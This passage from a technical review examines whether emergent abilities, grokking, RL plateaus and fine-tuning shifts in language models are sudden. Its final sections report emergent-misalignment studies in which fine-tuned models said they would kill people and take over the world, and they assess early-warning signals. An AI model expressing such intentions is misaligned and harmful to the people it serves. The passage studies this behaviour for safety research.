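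"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the metric creates the jumps, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Rescoring the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct the answer showed smooth improvement with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected when every token must be right for an answer to count.

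Wei and colleagues list GPT-3 as able to do three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters, but four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion. All-or-nothing scoring would produce this order, although longer sums are also harder.

A gradual rise can also look like a jump, on any measure, when the model sizes tested are far apart. The two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could use had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference.

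In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option is the most probable. This is weaker evidence that the metric creates the jumps if most BIG-Bench tasks use one of those measures anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea more directly on tasks where LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice score. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

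Schaeffer et al. also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to emerge. They conclude that some reported cases of emergent abilities in language models seem to come from the analysis, but they do not rule out that language models can have such abilities.

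### Thresholds on continuous measures

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. They think scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. In the main experiment, they trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, with a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

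On eight of the twelve benchmarks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects; C-Eval, its Chinese counterpart; and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

For MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues used the probability of the right answer. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but this needn't reflect any knowledge. A model that puts 70% on one of four options at random and 10% on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it learns to put 25% on every option, its score improves to 0.75, although it still knows none of the answers. The models did not get below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

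This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every threshold. The evidence doesn't cover the word problems, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match. The thresholds might also reflect models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, but RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think this is because RACE is easier.

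A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If models of different sizes train on the same amount of text, their loss follows:

loss(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^a

Here L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and a are positive constants. Performance then begins to rise where this curve crosses 2.2. The value 2.2 applies only to this text and tokenization.

The points include checkpoints from single runs, so these results also concern changes during training. Du and colleagues mention grokking as a possible parallel, but note that models in pretraining usually underfit their data. They suggest that a model could already fit some patterns, such as addition, while underfitting the rest. They did not measure whether the model had memorised the relevant examples first, so they have not shown a delay between memorisation and generalisation.

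The change at 2.2 is also a bend in the curve, after which performance climbs gradually. In a physical phase transition, the bend should get sharper in larger systems. The curves for the three model sizes roughly coincide, so they show no sign of sharpening, but Bi and colleagues argue that parameter count may be a poor measure of system size.

Another reply is that some tasks are impossible for small models. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. Like the finding that one-layer models could not form induction heads, this proves that real size thresholds can exist. It does not show that a shortage of layers caused the jumps on any particular benchmark.

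All-or-nothing scores can also be appropriate. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong place, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. A model that goes from 4% to 74% exact matches has become far more useful, even if its accuracy on each token improved smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute depends on what counts as mastering a task as well as on the score's mathematical form. The objection therefore does more to weaken the claim that such jumps are unpredictable than the claim that they matter.

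### The same objection applied to grokking

In modular arithmetic, the answer is a single token, so errors cannot compound over a long answer. Accuracy is still all-or-nothing, however, and this explains part of its abruptness. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the right one's score goes steadily from 4 points below the wrong one's to 4 points above it:

| Score difference | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
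|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4.02 | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Answer | wrong | wrong | tied | right | right |

The answer flips at one point, but the loss does not stay flat and then suddenly drop. In the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, held-out loss did follow that pattern, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot account for the whole jump there.

Progress measures were smoother than held-out loss, but they describe the network after a researcher has removed part of it. They therefore don't show that held-out loss hid gradual improvement in the complete network's answers, which were wrong until late in training. In Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic tests, by contrast, the smooth measure and the abrupt one were computed from the same outputs.

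Scoring cannot explain the delay either, because held-out loss in the original division experiment was also slow to improve.

### Many small jumps in a smooth total

Smooth overall loss and sudden gains in particular skills can also occur together without any help from the scoring. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that prediction depends on many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most frequently useful ones first. If the frequencies follow a power law, the kth skill is useful on a share of examples:

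p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

After the network has learned n skills, its average loss is approximately:

loss = a + constant × n^−α

Here α is positive and a is the loss that would remain if the network had every skill. If each skill uses the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size and the total loss follows a smooth power law, even though each skill still appears at a particular size.

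Michaud and colleagues built a task with this structure. In each of its 500 subtasks, the network had to decide whether the number of 1s at three particular positions in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Extra bits indicated which subtask applied. With α = 0.4, the most common subtask made up about 35% of the inputs and the 100th about 0.05%, so a sudden improvement on the 100th would hardly affect the total.

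The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. Larger networks also solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, although the pattern was noisier for network size than for the amount of data.

A skill might also appear late because it is rare. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the 100th most common skill takes about 630 times as many steps as the most common. The network doesn't have to memorise anything first, and in the single-pass runs it had no fixed training set to memorise.

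The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. The theory can account for this if most predictions depend on several skills. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because enough small jumps added together look like a smooth curve.

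The theory is also compatible with the objection about scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that if a benchmark requires a combination of skills, larger models are more likely to have all of them. Competition between memorising and general circuits could also create size thresholds, but it isn't needed to explain the 500 subtasks.

### Runs that split into successes and failures

Most plots of emergent abilities show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in size and random seed. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, the researchers trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

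At many sizes, the 200 runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that handled them badly. Larger networks had a greater chance of being in the successful group. To see how this affects a plot, suppose that successful runs score 90% and failures score 0%, and that the chance of success rises over five model sizes:

| Chance of success | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
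|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 9% | 27% | 45% | 63% | 81% |
| Most common score | 0% | 0% | tied | 90% | 90% |

The average rises evenly, but no run scores near 45%, and the most common score jumps. With one run per size, a researcher might see a jump at any of these sizes, or a jump followed by a collapse. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on the same data and found that results rose almost in a straight line with network size for some seeds and jumped for others.

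The runs still fell into two groups when scored with a continuous measure based on the worst token in each answer, so exact-match scoring did not create the split.

There was also a real threshold in size. Successful runs first appeared, quite suddenly, at three layers or, in the experiments on width, at two attention heads per layer. But most runs at that size still failed, and the typical run succeeded only in larger networks, so a plot with one run per size would probably overestimate the smallest network that can learn the task.

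Pretraining a large model many times would take too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues started from pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, the smaller model's runs scored either near 0% or at least 25%, while the larger model's runs consistently scored around or above 25%. The loss again showed two groups. Since guessing among four options gives 25%, a score near 0% means the model failed to answer in the required format. Because the split is mainly between runs that relearned the format and runs that didn't, and the runs shared most of their pretrained weights, it is weaker evidence about whether independently trained large models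 would differ in what they know.

Two groups at one size resemble two phases coexisting at a first-order transition. To support that interpretation, a researcher would have to show that the range of conditions in which both groups occur narrows as the system grows. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of MMLU questions for both Qwen2.5 models. They found two groups in each, and the larger model recovered the ability at much lower shares. But two model sizes are too few to show whether the range keeps narrowing.

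### Forecasting from smaller models

Emergent abilities may be easier to predict than their definition suggests. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on a task that the models could not yet do when given only a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning moved the point of emergence towards less capable models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further.

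They fitted a formula, which they call an emergence law, to the relation between the amount of fine-tuning data and the point of emergence. They then extended it back to the case without fine-tuning to forecast when the ability will appear in ordinary models. In some cases, this correctly predicted emergence in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

A factor of four in training compute is useful, but it is smaller than the gap between some models. PaLM began to beat chance on Word in Context somewhere between its models with 62 and 540 billion parameters, which differed in training compute by a factor of eight to ten. The method also needs a known task with training examples, so it cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

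### Benchmark jumps in 2026

Recent scores look even more abrupt than those from 2022. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, when the benchmark was released in March. According to the foundation's later results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

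Over a similar period, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model performance published by the research group Epoch AI, rose much more evenly. The best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is close to Epoch's reported trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is not evidence of a phase transition in any of the three senses. It doesn't come from a single training run, and the models don't form a series in which only size changes. They come from two companies and may differ in architecture, pretraining data, post-training and the computation they use to answer. Any of these could have raised the score, and the plot has no single control parameter.

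The software around a model can also change its score, even when the model's parameters stay the same. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, a program that connects every company's models to the test in the same way. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9%, about 37 percentage points higher, with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

The choice of scale also affects how sudden the rise looks. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the three scores are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, a fairly steady gain of about one unit a month. Three points from different products are too few to establish a trend on either scale. The steady index doesn't rule out sudden changes in particular skills.

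## Sudden changes in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Post-training may have produced some of the abrupt benchmark gains of 2026, and researchers can follow it step by step. Two sudden changes during post-training have been compared to grokking. In reinforcement learning, models have gone from almost never solving a type of problem to almost always solving it. In fine-tuning, models trained on narrow harmful data have begun to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

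### Learning from a pass or a fail

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model generates several attempts at each problem and a program checks them, for example by running the model's code on test cases. An attempt usually gets a reward of 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. Training makes the successful attempts more probable. The only correct solutions used in training are those the model generates.

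A common training method, GRPO, compares the attempts at one problem with each other. In its simplest form, each attempt counts in the update with this weight:

weight = reward of this attempt − average reward of all attempts at the same problem

If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its weight is 15/16 and each of the others has a weight of −1/16. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, all 16 fail on 99.8% of problems.

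### A jump on puzzles the model could not solve

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems where it starts with no measurable success. Their main task comes from Manufactoria, a Flash game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a programming language with a new syntax, so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining, and wrote 14 families of puzzles. In the HAS family, the model must write a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red.

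Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. The model made no progress when trained on 742 of them with the all-or-nothing reward. Sun and colleagues then made the reward equal to the share of test cases passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but it still almost never wrote a fully correct program.

Training worked when the researchers used the two rewards in sequence, giving partial credit for about 100 steps and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward. For roughly 450 steps after the switch, less than 1% of the model's attempts succeeded. The success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the trained model could also solve the test puzzles.

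Two published answers show how the model's programs changed with training. When asked for a program to find the sequence blue, red, red, red anywhere on a tape, the original model wrote one that rejects the tape at the first colour that doesn't fit. The trained model's program tracks how much of the sequence it has matched and resumes the search when a match fails.

Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, showed the same plateau and jump on HAS. Qwen3-4B also showed them on another task family, REGEX, in which the tape has to match a pattern, but its performance collapsed when training continued after the jump. The method failed on a harder task family, PREPEND, where partial credit rose a little but full success stayed at zero.

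Training on an easier family could replace partial credit, but only if it was related to the harder one. Qwen3-4B mastered HAS after training on basic puzzles and then REGEX, which involves matching patterns, as HAS does. It made little progress on HAS after training on basic puzzles and then COMPR, a family of similar difficulty that uses colours to stand for binary numbers and doesn't involve matching patterns.

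Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but their curves show success on the training puzzles themselves. At 48 puzzles per step, the model went through the training set about 29 times during the 450-step plateau, but it had hardly any correct solutions to memorise. The jump on the training puzzles therefore happened without any earlier memorisation.

### Tests of transfer

To see how far newly learned skills carry over, Sun and colleagues used a different programming task, predicting where an object bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. They trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 basic problems from six families, such as scenes with gravity or a rotating container. The model could already solve some of these, so the researchers used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. After training, the model did as follows on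 new problems:

| Test problems | Success |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | below 10% |
| New combinations of trained skills | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new kinds of motion | near zero |

The model succeeded on new combinations, so it had learned more than the answers to individual problems. In the two-step reasoning experiments, by contrast, networks could not combine facts that had never appeared in a training combination. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can merge two existing pieces. They tested transfer only before and after training, so we can't tell from their results whether it appeared with the jump or later.

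### Why an all-or-nothing reward produces a plateau

Suppose a task needs k correct steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. Its success rate is then:

success = q^k

All-or-nothing scoring also helped create jumps across model sizes, but there it affected only the measurement. In reinforcement learning, the score is the training signal too, so a low success rate slows learning.

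To see by how much, give each step its own adjustable number s, with q = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Raising one of these numbers slightly raises the success rate in proportion to:

q^k (1 − q)

If a teacher instead supplied the right answer at every step, the signal for each step would be 1 − q. With k = 10 and q = 0.5, the two signals are about 0.0005 and 0.5, a difference of a factor of 1,024. Training on the weaker signal in very small updates gives:

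| Training time | 0 | 400 | 500 | 540 | 568 | 590 | 691 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success per step, q | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Success on the whole task | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The success rate takes 500 units of time to reach 3% and only another 90 to reach 60%. The model improves throughout the plateau, but a 29-fold increase from 0.1% to 2.8% is hard to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%. Qwen3-4B's success rate may also have grown many times over during its 450 flat steps, and a logarithmic vertical axis would show whether it did.

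Partial credit for each correct step gives a signal of q(1 − q)/k. In this example that is 0.025 at the start, about 50 times the all-or-nothing signal, which helps explain why partial credit can get learning started. But test cases are not the same as steps of reasoning. A program that rejects every tape passes all the tests in which rejection is correct, and rewarding such programs may be why partial credit stopped helping after 100 training steps.

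Luck may also affect when the jump comes. With Sun and colleagues' settings, the model makes 768 attempts per training step, so at a success rate of 0.01% it succeeds about once every 13 steps.

### Mixtures of easy and hard problems

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that plateaus of this kind can arise in a simplified transformer. In each problem, the model must apply a list of L instructions, in order, to a starting state. It can already carry out any single instruction, but it has to learn which one to attend to at each step. It earns a reward only if the final state is right.

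Reinforcement learning succeeds on short lists. On lists well beyond a critical length, the initial training signal shrinks exponentially as the list length L grows. The model then guesses among d possible states, and a correct guess provides almost no information about where it should have attended. Training on the correct intermediate states avoids this problem because the model gets feedback at every step.

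Huang and colleagues then consider training on a mixture of list lengths, each R times the previous one. Short and long lists use the same attention mechanism, so training on short lists also helps with long ones, but the benefit can take a long time to appear. If the right instruction scores 5 points above every other, the softmax gives it 94% of the attention in a list of 10 instructions, but only 13% in a list of 1,000. A model can therefore master short lists while doing no better than chance on long ones.

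When R is large, the theory gives these times, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

plateau ≈ (L_max/η) × d^(C−1)

rise ≤ (L_max/η) × L

Here L_max is the longest length in the mixture, η is the size of the training updates, and C is a large constant that determines the longest list the model can learn without help from shorter ones. The plateau lasts from 99% success on one length to 1% success on the next, and the rise lasts from 1% to 99% success on that next length. Since L is smaller than d, the rise is far shorter than the plateau.

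Throughout the plateau, training on the short lists continues to sharpen the model's attention, even though success on them is already close to its maximum. With a small R, such as 2, the plateau is much shorter, because the next length starts to give a useful signal before the model has fully mastered the current one. Similarly, in experiments on multiplication, models progressed steadily from easy to hard when the numbers of digits in the mixture were close together, while wide gaps led to late jumps or lasting plateaus.

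The theory assumes that all the problems need the same underlying skill. Sun and colleagues' comparison of REGEX and COMPR suggests that a shared skill matters as much as difficulty, since both families were about equally hard but only REGEX prepared the model for HAS.

### Scarce reward compared with competing solutions

In grokking on arithmetic tables, the network has already memorised answers that fit its training data, and the general circuit must overtake them. In the reinforcement learning cases, the model has no working solution and learns slowly because it rarely succeeds. Huang and colleagues call their plateaus "grokking-type", but they calculate the reward over all possible problems, so their model has no fixed training set to memorise.

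The two causes also call for different remedies. More training examples shorten the delay on an arithmetic table. More puzzles that the model can't solve would not help it earn a reward, but partial credit or easier related problems can. The two-parameter network near a saddle point is a closer match for the reinforcement learning plateau, because its learning also speeds up as performance improves and no memorised solution impedes it.

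Reinforcement learning could still produce a grokking-like delay. After its first successes, a model might memorise solutions to particular training puzzles and only later learn the general method. To detect this, researchers would have to measure success on both training and held-out puzzles at every checkpoint around the jump.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model then answered unrelated questions by saying it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. This is called emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues drew an analogy between it and grokking.

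Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the point in training at which the change happens. They kept the model's own weights fixed and trained a very small add-on, which changes a weight matrix W as follows:

new weights = W + c × b aᵀ

The scale c is fixed and training adjusts only the two vectors a and b, so researchers can follow the whole change by tracking two directions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how Turner and colleagues measured whether such a vector v was turning at step t:

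turning = cosine of the angle between (v at t−5 − v at t) and (v at t+5 − v at t)

The value is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, 0 if its path turns through a right angle and 1 if it doubles back. Turner and colleagues reported that the model shifted sharply from aligned to misaligned behaviour and learned the relevant direction in a narrow window of training.

### Is the change sharp?

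Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B and a dataset of risky financial advice. The model became misaligned, and the turning measure also peaked near step 200, but misaligned answers did not increase at the same time. When they then trained the model on safe advice and later on risky advice again, the measure rose and fell many times, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

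This counts against using the peak as a general marker of misalignment. However, Rao and colleagues compare the plot of turning from the small add-on with misalignment scores from a run with much larger add-ons throughout the model, which weakens the comparison.

They also found that a small difference in the data can make a change look sudden. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to undo the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, training on risky advice again made the model misaligned again.

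Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual change. In most of their fine-tuning runs, misalignment roughly tracked the logarithm of the training loss, rising as the loss fell. This suggests that the harmful behaviour grows with how much the model learns from the narrow data. Misalignment could still rise suddenly during training, because the loss sometimes fell very quickly.

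The scoring method matters here too. Rao and colleagues had another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A steady decline in the alignment ratings can produce a jump in such a count. The choice of questions also has a large effect. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that in Betley and colleagues' study, about 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to a larger set chosen in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that the usual tests can count a loss of capability as misalignment, and that models with similar overall scores can behave very differently.

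### Misalignment after the narrow task

If models learned the narrow task first and became broadly misaligned later, the comparison with grokking would be stronger. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for this delay by fine-tuning 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, from two random starting points each, and saving checkpoints. Only two models became misaligned both times. In the seven runs with significant misalignment, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment was close to zero until step 8 of 40 and then rose sharply.

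The models saw the data only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein measured the coding skill with a separate validation test. They had therefore already generalised this narrow skill when the broader change came. This resembles the late learning of sentence structure, where accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off first, rather than a move from memorised answers to a rule.

The delay may also be shorter than it looks, because Schreiber and Goldstein date misalignment from when it becomes statistically significant and could miss a small early increase. The delay also depends on the data. With reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after only 39% of the training progress. Bad medical advice is itself close to what the misalignment test measures, so it is harder to separate learning the task from failing the test.

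### Behaviour that changes after the gradient peaks

Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied the transition using order parameters based on the model's answers, such as their alignment with human values. They found that behaviour changed well after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the model's parameters. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's account of the study, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and declined last, after changes in style and persona. Describing the change with order parameters does not by itself make it a phase transition in the physical sense.

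This lag resembles grokking in that the network changes internally before its behaviour does, but it could have a much simpler cause. The gradient norm is roughly like a speed, whereas behaviour depends on how far the parameters have travelled. Suppose the size of the updates follows a bell curve centred on step 100, with a standard deviation of 20 steps, and harmful answers appear once the parameters have covered 90% of the total distance. The harmful answers will then appear at about step 126, some 26 steps after the updates peak, even without a memorised solution masking the change.

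The change in behaviour would resemble grokking more closely if the network already had a working harmful tendency that another part of it was suppressing. Researchers could test for this by removing parts of the network at a checkpoint between the gradient peak and the change in behaviour. If harmful answers appeared only when they scaled up the add-on, the direction would already be in place but too weak to affect behaviour.

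### Signals found before or after the event

Both signals come from studies of completed runs, like most of the early-warning evidence from pretraining. The turning measure also uses the parameters from five steps later, so it can't be calculated for the current step. Rao and colleagues' results suggest that a peak in one run may not mean the same thing in another. Neither signal has been shown to forecast misalignment in a new run using a threshold fixed in advance.

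In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) propose using false statements as a warning of malicious behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on flawed medical or mathematical data and tested it every two steps. In the medical runs, false statements increased from step 2, while malicious behaviour began at steps 14 to 16. Park and colleagues report a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps. This lead can't be the time between the two onsets, because malicious behaviour had begun by step 16.

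More seriously, an alarm based on false statements would have wrongly signalled malicious behaviour in the mathematical runs, where false statements rose above 60 on a 100-point scale but malicious behaviour stayed below 1. Park and colleagues did not test whether stopping at the first warning would have prevented the harm in the medical runs.
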